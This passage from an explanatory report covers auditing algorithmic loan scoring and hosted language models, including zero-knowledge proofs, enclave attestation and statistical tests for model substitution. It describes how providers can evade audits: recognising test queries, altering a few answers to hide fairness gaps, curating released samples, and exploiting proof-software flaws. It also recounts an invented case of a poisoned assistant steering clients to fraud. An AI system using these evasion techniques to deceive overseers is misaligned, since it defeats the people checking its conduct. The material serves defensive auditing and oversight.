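Wang divides the model into layers and makes separate proofs for each, linked by commitments to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Several computers can then work on the proof at once. For a model with 12 layers, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes. The NanoZK times in the table below are projections, because the largest complete layer Wang measured was a sixth as wide as GPT-2's.

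*ZKTorch* (2025) directly compared its system with ZKML, a 2024 system, on the same computer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, also from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers). The other rows come from Wang.

| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
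| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | 3,601 seconds | 19 seconds | 7.8 KB |
| ZKTorch (2025) | GPT-2 | 599 seconds | 12 seconds | – |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds | – | 101 KB |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2 | About 14 minutes, or 2 minutes with 12 graphics processors (projected) | About 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads (projected) | 83 KB |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 183 KB |

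The systems ran on different hardware, so the table is a poor guide to which is best. It shows that proving one output of a small or medium-sized language model takes between about 20 seconds and an hour. The largest models now in use are far bigger than any in the table.

At 599 seconds each, proofs for a million applicants would take one computer 19 years. The company can instead commit to each decision on the day it is made, which takes a fraction of a second, and make the proof only if someone complains. Proofs for 500 complaints would take about three and a half days. To make proofs later, the company must keep the model, the data and the random numbers, which again raises the question of how long it has to retain its records.

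The proof applies only to a version of the model whose numbers are rounded to whole numbers. If the company uses the original model for daily decisions and the rounded version only for proofs, the two could disagree about an applicant close to the threshold. The company can avoid this by using the rounded version for all applicants.

### Proofs that a model is fair

A proof of one output cannot show that a scoring model treats groups alike. The usual measure is the gap between their approval rates:

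gap = | P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B) |

In the earlier example, where two groups had 640 and 480 approvals per 1,000 applicants, the gap is 0.16. The company could prove each of the 2,000 outputs and then the total, but this is slow. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) also point out in *FairZK* that the result holds only for those 2,000 people. It may not hold for next year's applicants.

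Their system examines the model's weights instead. It also uses the difference between the groups' averages for each input, such as income, and a limit on how far anyone's input may lie from their group's average. The weights in each layer of a neural network determine the maximum factor by which that layer can enlarge a difference between its inputs. Multiplying the initial difference by each layer's maximum factor gives an upper limit on the gap in the outputs. Zhang and colleagues proved such a limit for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, whereas FairProof, from 2024, took several minutes for a network with 130 parameters.

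The limit has the advantage of covering any group of people who fit the summary figures. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking those figures from census data, but loan applicants may differ from the general population. Their limit is on the gap in the model's average output, and a cut-off at 620 can turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in approvals if many applicants score close to it.

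*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove a property closer to the individual case, local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the result. A lender could use it to show that a refusal did not depend on whether the applicant rounded her income to the nearest €50. The software finds upper and lower limits for each layer by ordinary search, outside the proof, and then proves only that the limits are correct. Earlier systems could handle networks with about 100 parameters. For a network with 2.9 million, the proof took 5 minutes to generate and 10 seconds to check.

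None of these proofs by itself settles the legal question about outcomes. Under the Second Circuit's test, a court must also consider whether the defendant can justify the practice, and no formula can determine that.

### Proofs of training

A company might claim that it trained its model only on repayment histories, with no data on religion. To prove this, it commits to the training data and the finished model and proves that the declared training method produces that model from that data. A second proof can show that the data had no column for religion, although a postcode might still act as a proxy for it.

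A full proof for a neural network takes a great deal of computation because training repeats a calculation thousands of times. ZKAUDIT, from 2024, needed 328 seconds for one training step on an image model with 3.5 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 38 days.

Decision trees are a more promising case, and a more relevant one because many lenders use them. XGBoost is a popular method that builds a series of trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves, without repeating the training, that a model came from this method. The proof runs every training example through the finished trees and confirms that each branch was the best one available. In a test on records of about 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted, the proof for a model of 100 trees took 22 minutes over a fast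 local network and 38 minutes over a slower one.

The two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes of data, and the regulator's computer had to take part throughout. Only that regulator can rely on the resulting proof, so an applicant's lawyer could not check it a year later. Melissaris and colleagues also had to modify XGBoost to use whole numbers, so a lender would have to switch to their version. The change reduced accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point.

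*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model does on a test, although its name stands for a proof of training. This avoids the computation that training proofs require. An auditor first decides what to measure, such as the difference in error between two groups of applicants. The company then commits to its model, and the auditor chooses the test cases only after that. This order stops the company from tuning the model to the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

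Liang and colleagues report that producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. The company also has to commit to the model once, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. These figures are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, on invented inputs, so a complete proof might take longer. Even so, this seems the most useful of the three kinds of proof for a regulator, who generally cares more about what a model does than about how the company made it.

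### Checking decisions at random

A regulator who is allowed to see confidential records does not need a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose the scoring company commits to every decision in March. In April the regulator picks some of them at random, and the company opens those commitments. The regulator then reruns the model on the recorded data and compares the scores. A commitment the company cannot open counts as a failure.

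If the company departed from its rule in a fraction f of its decisions, the chance that k random checks find at least one case is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a fraction f = 1% of decisions deviate from the declared rule, k = 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one deviation. That holds about as well for a million applicants as for ten thousand. Rarer deviations need more checks, roughly 3 divided by f for the same 95% chance. If one decision in 1,000 deviates, about 3,000 checks are needed, which a computer can do in minutes for an ordinary scoring model.

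The regulator's choice of records must be unpredictable and must come after the company's commitments. If the company could guess which records the regulator would ask for, it could follow the declared rule only in those. A public dice roll would be enough to make the choice unpredictable.

Random checks are good at detecting widespread cheating but are likely to miss cheating aimed at one person. If the company altered one score in a million, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Anyone with a score should therefore be able to demand that the company open theirs. The regulator can also concentrate on scores the company would benefit from altering, such as those just below 620.

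The same approach works inside a single decision. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the company commits to all the intermediate results of a run and reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4, compared with 388 seconds to make a zkLLM proof for a model of 7 billion parameters. But the evidence takes up about 3.4 megabytes, exposes the weights along the path, and can miss a change elsewhere. Wang likewise lets an auditor check only some layers. If the auditor checks 3 of 12 layers at random on each of 10 occasions, a company that tampers with one layer every time has about a 6% chance of escaping detection. Wang also ranks layers by their influence on the output so that an auditor can start with the most important, but a company that knew the ranking would tamper with the others.

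### The legal case for zero-knowledge proofs

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "verification dilemma" for a choice between revealing much more than the fact one wants to prove and leaving that fact unproven. People often face this choice in legal matters. In one lawsuit the article describes, the campaign data firm TargetSmart showed its code and client information to a potential investor. TargetSmart later alleged that the investor had represented its main competitor and had leaked the information to that competitor.

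TargetSmart had a confidentiality agreement. Bamberger and colleagues argue that such agreements help too little, because they offer compensation only after a leak, for harm that is hard to prove. A zero-knowledge proof would limit what the other side learns. They apply this idea to privacy, business deals, government oversight and lawsuits over trade secrets. In government oversight, they would use these proofs to prove which algorithm an agency used and whether it has a required property.

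The scoring company is in the same position as TargetSmart. If it shows its model to the applicant's expert, it risks a leak, and if it refuses, a court may suspect that it has something to hide. The company could answer two of her questions without risking a leak by proving that version 4.2 gave her a score of 612 and would have done so whatever her sex. With such a proof available, it could no longer cite secrecy as a reason not to answer.

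Shafi Goldwasser, one of the article's authors, introduced zero-knowledge proofs with two colleagues in 1985. They were mostly of theoretical interest for decades, until cryptocurrencies made them practical. In 2017 the bank ING published software that lets customers prove that a figure such as their income falls within a required range without revealing the figure. Researchers have also designed a way for inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works.

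Secret surveillance in the United States is perhaps the closest precedent for the loan. Federal judges issue sealed orders for people's electronic data, and the technology companies that comply are often forbidden to tell their customers. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle, Goldwasser and others designed a system in which the judge, the investigators and the company each publish commitments to what they did, then prove that their actions are consistent, for example that the company handed over only what the order allowed. The courts can also calculate totals across many judges without revealing individual cases. The researchers showed that a prototype could handle as many orders as federal courts issue.

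Their design has several parties commit separately, which makes it harder for any one of them to falsify the record. The bank, the scoring company and the payroll-data company could each commit separately too. If the bank committed to the €3,400 income on the applicant's form and the scoring company committed to the €2,900 it used, no one could prove that the two figures were equal.

### False inputs, unlawful rules and unreadable proofs

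A proof does not show that its inputs are true. On 3 March the scoring company used an income of €2,900 when the applicant earned €3,400, and a proof that 612 follows from €2,900 would have succeeded. The best answer is to give the applicant the key to the commitment that holds her data, so that she can see the figures the company used. She is the person most likely to notice a wrong one. The payroll-data company could also sign the figure it supplied, and the proof could include a check of the signature. This would show who supplied the figure, but not that it is correct.

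False inputs are more dangerous in proofs about groups. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is hard to prove that the visa lottery included only real applicants. A lender could invent a few hundred approved applicants from a disadvantaged group and then give a valid proof that the gap in approval rates in its committed data is small. Applicants would have to be able to confirm that they are in the data, and someone would have to check it for invented people.

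A company can also prove that it followed an unlawful rule. If the model takes 15 points off for certain postcodes, the proof shows that it did so for everyone who lives there. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a commitment preserves the rule for a court, which can order the company to open it. The company cannot swap a discriminatory model for a neutral one between the complaint and the hearing. The company can also prove some properties of the rule in advance, for example that reversing an applicant's sex would not change the score. That proof does not detect inputs that correlate with sex.

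Kroll describes a deeper difficulty in a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*. A proof needs an exact statement, but legislators often leave laws vague because they could never agree on exact ones. Nobody can prove in zero knowledge that a score is "fair" or that a practice is "necessary". Kroll proposes proving the technical facts and leaving the legal argument to people. That is reasonable, but it gives some power to whoever chooses the statement to be proved. A company will volunteer to prove that it applied its model consistently, but it may be slower to prove how many points a person lost because of their postcode. The regulator or the court should therefore decide what the company has to prove. Even with a proof, the company should still have to hand over documents, because they may reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

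The last objection is that a judge would have to rely on a proof that no person can read. Judges already rely on digital signatures and DNA analysis, which few of them could check by hand. A zero-knowledge proof has the advantage that each side's expert can check it with a program that gives a yes or no within seconds or minutes. Wang puts the chance that a false proof passes at less than 1 in 10³⁶, if the underlying cryptography is secure and the software is correct.

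The software is the weaker point. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps in earlier systems that would have let a dishonest company pass. The arithmetic in these proofs wraps round at a very large number, like a clock at twelve, and some systems did not fully check for this. A company could exploit that gap to reverse the result of a comparison, making a worse branch of a decision tree appear better. In the loan example, this could make a score of 630 appear to be below 620. The opposing expert should therefore run the checker and also examine the program that turns the rule into equations. That program can be public even if the model's weights are secret.

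A large quantum computer could also break many of these proof systems, including Wang's, so a regulator should check each proof when it arrives and record the date.

Even a perfect proof would not give the applicant the explanation that the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. It would show her that the rule gave 612, but not that the unpaid debt was the reason.

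## Checking which model the provider ran

Suppose a regulator audits version 4.2 of the scoring model in January and finds nothing wrong. By March the scoring company may be running something else, because another model is cheaper or because an engineer forgot to update one of the servers. The decision records could still list the version as 4.2. A zero-knowledge proof for each decision would expose the difference, but such proofs are slow to generate for a language model.

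The risk is greater if the scoring company rents a language model from somebody else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model, or a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits. The provider may also redirect requests to another model when the right one is busy. Many providers let customers choose a fixed version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that customers have no practical way to check that they keep getting it.

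### How hardware attestation works

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops all other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. For the loan, attestation would work like this:

1. The scoring company starts its scoring program in an enclave on the cloud company's machine, and the processor hashes the program as it loads.
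2. The program hashes the model file and compares the result with the hash of version 4.2, which is part of the program's own code. If the two differ, the program stops.
3. The bank sends the enclave a random number. The processor signs the program's hash and the random number with a secret key that cannot leave the chip.
4. The bank checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's published key, that the hash belongs to the program the regulator audited, and that the random number is the one it sent. The last check stops the company from reusing an old attestation.

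The second step matters because companies often load the model separately from the program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that checks its model in this way before loading it.

The bank now knows what is running in one enclave, but not whether the score of 612 came from it. The company could keep one attested server for the bank to check and score real applicants on another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new signing key when it starts, and the attestation ties that key to the enclave. The enclave then signs every score with the key. If the bank rejects scores without a valid signature, the company cannot use a different model undetected.

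*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes signed records of this kind for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring instructions secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to the model, but an appeal board must be able to check that the model used the same instructions for every applicant. Each record contains the result, the time, a hash of the model and instructions, and two hashes of the application, one as the applicant submitted it and one as the model received it. In the loan case, an auditor with both documents could use those two hashes to confirm that the applicant wrote €3,400 and the model received €2,900. The proposal is only a design, and Bicakci has not measured what it would cost to run.

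A hash is also useless to the bank unless someone can identify the program it belongs to. The usual solution is to publish the program's source code, so that anyone can build the program and compare hashes, and to keep only the model's weights secret. The hash also describes the program only as it was at the start, so it will not reveal that an attacker changed the program later. *EnclaveX* (2026) tries to detect such changes with a component that measures the application while it runs.

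### Attested audits and their cost

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect an audit to the model that customers later use. Their design has three stages:

- **Preparation (optional):** an enclave compresses the model and attests that the smaller version came from the original.
- **Audit:** the provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, with hashes of the model and the test.
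- **Use:** an enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that names the model and its audit result.

The provider never sees the questions, so it cannot tune the model to them. An applicant's lawyer could trace the 612 to a particular model and see how it did in the audit.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor. Most of the difference between the enclave and the graphics processor arises because these enclaves cannot use a graphics processor, and little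 of it comes from the protection itself. On the same number of processor cores, the model produced 1.84 tokens a second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside.

Nvidia's newer graphics processors have protected areas of their own, which removes most of that overhead. Cai and colleagues ran another model with 8 billion parameters on one of them, handling 64 requests at a time. Protection reduced total output by 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion parameters. An ordinary scoring model does not need a graphics processor, so a scoring company would find it hard to argue that attestation is too expensive.

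A scoring company that rents a language model might have a better excuse for not attesting its answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined four large services (Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) and found that none offers attested answers through its normal interface. Amazon and Google already rent out machines with enclaves, and Ansari concludes that the obstacle is the vendors' choice of products rather than missing technology. Microsoft was not among the four, and Bicakci cites an Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave under a public policy listing the approved versions. A scoring company that runs its own model could rent an enclave today.

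### Whom the verifier has to trust

The bank has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe and to have built the enclave without serious flaws. It also has to trust whoever can touch the machine, and physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 weakened that trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that enclaves are meant to resist hostile software rather than physical attacks, so a verifier has to check separately where the machine is and who can get to it.

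The risk of physical tampering is fairly low in the loan example. The scoring company has a motive to cheat but cannot open the cloud company's machines, and the cloud company can open them but has little reason to care about one applicant's score. An enclave on the scoring company's own premises would be weaker evidence, because the company could open the machine itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model.

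Somebody also has to keep the list of approved hashes. If the scoring company keeps it, the company can add version 4.1 the day after a complaint and say it was always approved. Bicakci sees the same conflict of interest when a public agency keeps its own list, and would prefer that a regulator or another independent body keep it. Publishing each entry in a tamper-evident log would at least show when it was added.

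Like a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation does not show that the model is fair or that its inputs are correct.

### Comparing the service's answers with the declared model's

An outsider can also test the service without special hardware. This is easy with an ordinary scoring model, which always gives the same score for the same data. During the January audit, the regulator records the scores for 100 invented applicants. In March, it submits the same applicants to the live service. A single different score shows that something has changed. If the new version gives a different score from version 4.2 for 2% of applicants, the chance that at least one of the 100 scores will differ is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

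Language models are harder to test because the same model gives different answers to the same question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare answers from a trusted copy of the declared model with answers from the service, using a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of 10 answers per prompt from both the trusted copy and the service. Each answer was at most 50 tokens long.

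The test measures the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. With p and p′ as answers from the declared model, and q and q′ as answers from the service, the distance between the two collections is

distance = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

Suppose two answers from the declared model agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the model and an answer from the service agree at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the service ran the declared model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

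Even if both collections of answers come from the same source, chance will produce some distance between them. To find out how much, the auditor can randomly shuffle the answers between the two collections and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. With this rule, the auditor will wrongly accuse an honest service about one time in 20.

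In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across the cases, though it was much weaker against the mildest compression. It detected every replacement of one model with another, except between some closely related Llama versions, where it detected about three-quarters of the swaps.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that nine companies said ran one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven services, including all four from Perplexity, gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published model. Some differed as much as a completely different model would have. Each audit cost no more than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The test could not show why the services differed. A company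 might have compressed the model to save money, or made a mistake in the software that picks each token.

### Where detection fails

Cai and colleagues found several ways to get past such tests. The two-sample test succeeded less than 20% of the time against compressed versions of smaller models. It worked better with larger models, but it did no better than chance when the provider mixed its answers so that only 20% came from the compressed model. Exam questions did not help much either, because a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.8% on a standard exam, against 78.2% for the original.

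A provider can also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. If an auditor is measuring the gap in approvals between two groups, the provider can change a few answers to hide it. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), changing two answers out of 400 is enough to hide an excess gap of 0.01. The paper proposes mixing in questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, so that the provider risks being caught each time it changes an answer.

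Substitution is easier to detect when a service reports the probability its model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that these probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the services available to the study through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, supplied them, and a provider that wanted to hide a substitution could stop doing so.

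More recent methods achieve more with text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for questions where the model's top answers are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model can then noticeably alter its answers. It reports costing one-thirtieth as much as comparable methods. *KBF* (2026) tests facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, and an audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

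*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) covers providers that send only some requests to a substitute model. Its method, IRIS, asks a service for random digits or strings, because language models' answers to such requests are biased in ways that differ from model to model. If the provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute, and 90% of the substitute's answers are ones the declared model would almost never give, 32 questions have about a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer, by the same formula as for random checks of decisions. Halving the share of requests sent to the substitute roughly doubles the number of questions needed, or roughly quadruples it if the two models are so similar that no single answer identifies the substitute.

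In a test on 17 commercial models, IRIS used 80 questions and, 85% of the time, caught a provider that replaced 30% of its answers, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These results exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs of models, many of them close relatives, because they were too hard to tell apart. A dishonest provider would probably choose a close relative as the substitute. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) gives the same reason for doubting tests that rely on output alone.

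A difference detected by IRIS may not mean that the provider ran a different model. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that offered the same open model, they could tell the companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs, probably because of compression and differences in software. The method also needs a service that answers free-form questions. A scoring company could therefore use it on its language model supplier, but the bank could not use it on a scoring service that accepts only loan applications.

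The worst results come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three of them by matching answers to known models, and 11 failed. Two services sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These figures are weak evidence about established companies. The researchers also checked their methods on services whose true model they knew. One method, a two-sample test, missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the honest cases. If 10 services in 100 were cheating, a regulator who tested each service once would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about four honest ones. About a third of the flags would be false, so a flag justifies demanding records and testing again but is seldom enough to prove a breach.

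Passing the check can also be misleading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked genuine at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. Similarly, the provider could be running version 4.2 as declared, but with a setting that turns a blank box into zero years in a job. An attestation should therefore cover the settings as well as the model file.

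### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Cooperation needed from the provider | What it shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | About 3% less output for a language model on a recent graphics processor; small for an ordinary scoring model | The provider must run the model in an enclave and sign each score | Which program and model produced a particular score | Physical attacks; hardware flaws; a list of approved hashes that the provider controls |
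| Statistical tests | Often under $1 per audit | None beyond normal access, but the auditor needs the declared model or its earlier answers | Whether the service's answers during the test resemble the declared model's | Partial substitution; compressed or closely related models; a provider that recognises the test; harmless differences that look suspicious |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 20 seconds to an hour for one output of a small or medium-sized language model; far less for a scorecard | The provider must commit to the model in advance and make the proof | That the committed model gives this score for the committed data | Too slow for the largest models; errors in the proof software |

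Ansari expects attested answers from the big language model services to be feasible within two to three years, and zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models in five to ten. A lender with an ordinary scoring model does not have to wait for either.

The methods also differ in whether they can still help an applicant who complains in 2028 about a refusal in March 2026. Attestation helps only if the enclave signed her score at the time and somebody kept the signature. The company can still make a zero-knowledge proof if it published its commitments in 2026 and kept the material behind them. A statistical test run in 2028 can only examine the service as it is then, so she would need a regulator or a customer to have tested it around the time of her refusal.

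## Testing a provider's decisions from outside

An auditor without any of the scoring company's records can still learn a lot about how its system behaves by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one trait, collecting the results that real applicants received, or querying the scoring service with invented data.

### Paired applications

Suppose a regulator submits two applications that are identical except for the postcode, and they score 627 and 612. An ordinary scoring model always gives the same score for the same data, so this one pair proves that the postcode lowered the second applicant's score by 15 points. The law may allow that, but the company can no longer deny that the postcode affects its scores.

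Decisions that involve people or chance need more pairs. A bank employee may approve a file on Monday and refuse its twin on Tuesday for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait. Suppose testers send 200 pairs, each with a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. Both get the same answer in 170 pairs, only the man gets the loan in 22, and only the woman gets it in 8. If sex made no difference, the 30 pairs with different answers should split roughly evenly. The auditor measures how far they depart from an even split:

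z = (22 − 8) / √(22 + 8) ≈ 2.6

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the result and the average expected from chance alone. Statisticians usually call a result significant when z is above about 2, because chance produces a gap that large only about one time in 20.

Economists have long tested employers this way. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 9.7% of the time, and those with typically Black names 6.5%.

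Loan decisions are harder to test, because the scoring company looks applicants up in a credit register, where an invented person has no entries. A false loan application may also be an offence. A regulator could arrange test entries in the register, or a bank could send test files through its own account with the scoring company.

Paired tests can also miss indirect discrimination. If the model has no field for ethnic origin, changing the applicant's name will never change the score, even if postcode acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. The tester has to vary the postcode instead, and then show separately that most residents of the penalised postcodes belong to one group.

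### Approval rates and the four-fifths guideline

To test a claim about outcomes, the auditor compares approval rates among real applicants. Suppose the bank approved 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The ratio of the two rates is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies wrote the guidelines for hiring and promotion, so 0.8 is only a rule of thumb for loans.

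The ratio does not show whether the gap could be luck. For that, the auditor calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the approval rate for everyone together. Here p is 105/200 = 0.525, the bottom of the fraction is about 0.071, and z is 0.15 / 0.071, or about 2.1. If the bank treated both groups alike, a gap this large would turn up about 3 times in 100.

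With 20 people in each group, the same rates give 12 approvals in the first group and 9 in the second. The ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 0.95, and luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. Two more approvals in the second group would raise the ratio to 0.92. An applicant who has gathered 40 refusal and approval letters from an online forum therefore has a reason to ask for more data, but very little evidence that the provider treats the two groups differently.

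Large samples cause the opposite problem. If a lender approves 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 57% of 10,000 from another, z is about 4.3, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. But the ratio is 0.95, well above the guideline. Whether a reliable gap of 3 points matters is a legal question.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 95% and 90% for two groups give a ratio of about 0.95, which suggests little disparity. The corresponding refusal rates are 5% and 10%, so people in the second group are refused twice as often.

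When an auditor collects decision letters from a bank's applicants, people who were refused are more likely to send theirs in. If they are three times as likely to do so as approved applicants in both groups, true approval rates of 60% and 45% will appear as 33% and 21%, and the ratio between them will drop from 0.75 to 0.64 with no change in the bank's decisions. The auditor can avoid this by comparing odds. The odds of approval are 60 to 40 in the first group and 45 to 55 in the second, so the first group's odds are 1.83 times as high. That figure stays at 1.83 in the skewed sample, as long as the skew is the same in both groups.

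Auditors often have to guess who belongs to which group. Regulation B limits what American lenders may ask about race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates can shrink or inflate the measured gap between groups. The groups may also differ in income or debts, which auditors can account for by comparing only applicants with similar finances. They have to choose these comparisons carefully, because comparing only people from the same postcode would remove the effect that a claimant might be complaining about.

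### What each level of access can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigation depends first on what the investigator can access. They distinguish white-box access (the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it), grey-box access (the logs, settings and other material around a model that somebody else holds) and black-box access (only the inputs and outputs). The table applies their distinction to the loan.

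| Access | Who might have it | What they can examine | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A regulator or consumer group with no records | Applications, scores, refusals and response times | That the postcode changes the score; that approval rates differ between groups; seldom why |
| Grey-box | The bank | The requests it sent, the scores it received, its lending policy and its employees' actions | Whether an error was already in the bank's file or arose after the bank sent it; whether an employee could have overruled the score |
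| White-box | The scoring company, or an expert it must admit | Weights, training data and test reports | How many points each input cost; which training data led to that; whether another model would have a smaller gap |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant, which runs on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data it used to adapt the model, and reports this with high confidence. The firm can show from its logs that its policy checks ran as configured and that a corrupted document alone does not explain the behaviour, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused this. The provider has also updated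 the model by then, so the regulator is examining a different version.

The evidence that best explains a failure, such as training data and weights, also lasts longest, but it usually stays with the provider. Records closest to the event, such as the exact text the model received, are lost within moments unless somebody has already arranged to save them. The person harmed usually has neither kind of evidence.

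The framework is a reasonable guide to what to ask for, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tried it on a set of real investigations. Its confidence levels suit questions about causes better than questions about breach. With access only to the scoring service, an investigator can use a single pair of scores from an ordinary model to establish with near certainty that the postcode affects the score. But an expert with every weight in the model would still need the bank's results to work out how many people from each group it refused.

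Stephen Casper and colleagues made the argument about access before the framework existed, in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They pointed out that an auditor who can only query a model may miss rare failures and cannot look inside it to find where to search. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. For the loan, that would include an engineer's written warning about postcodes, which no number of test applications would uncover.

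### How a provider can pass a test that it should fail

The most direct way to defeat such a test is to treat auditors differently from everyone else. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that Uber did this to city officials. A tool called Greyball identified people who seemed to be investigating illegal rides and showed them nonexistent cars in the app. A scoring company could similarly recognize test files, which often arrive in near-identical pairs, minutes apart, from a regulator's account, and send them to a fairer model (a form of model substitution). Testers can reduce this risk by sending the two files in a pair weeks apart, through different banks, with small irrelevant differences between them. They then need more pairs, because those differences add noise.

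A provider can also continually alter its training data or its model so that outsiders cannot determine how the system works, a practice that *Automating DSA Enforcement* (Piovano, Vescovo and Poncibò, 2025) describes as "algorithmic laundering". If an auditor tests a model in March and reports in June, the company can reply that it replaced the model in April. Ordinary retraining has the same effect without any bad intent, and an outsider may be unable to tell the two apart.

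If the company supplies the data for the audit, it can choose data that make it look fair. Suppose it scored 1,000 people from each of two groups, and the bank approved 600 from the first and 450 from the second. The company could release 200 files from each group, with 110 approvals and 90 refusals in both. If it picks at random among the approved files and among the refused ones, no single file will look odd, and the sample will show no gap between the groups. In 2020 Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues described a more careful method, which chooses a sample that looks fair but resembles the full data so closely that standard statistical tests have trouble detecting the selection. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample from a full set of decisions that the company committed to beforehand.

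### What a manipulation-resistant audit can and cannot do

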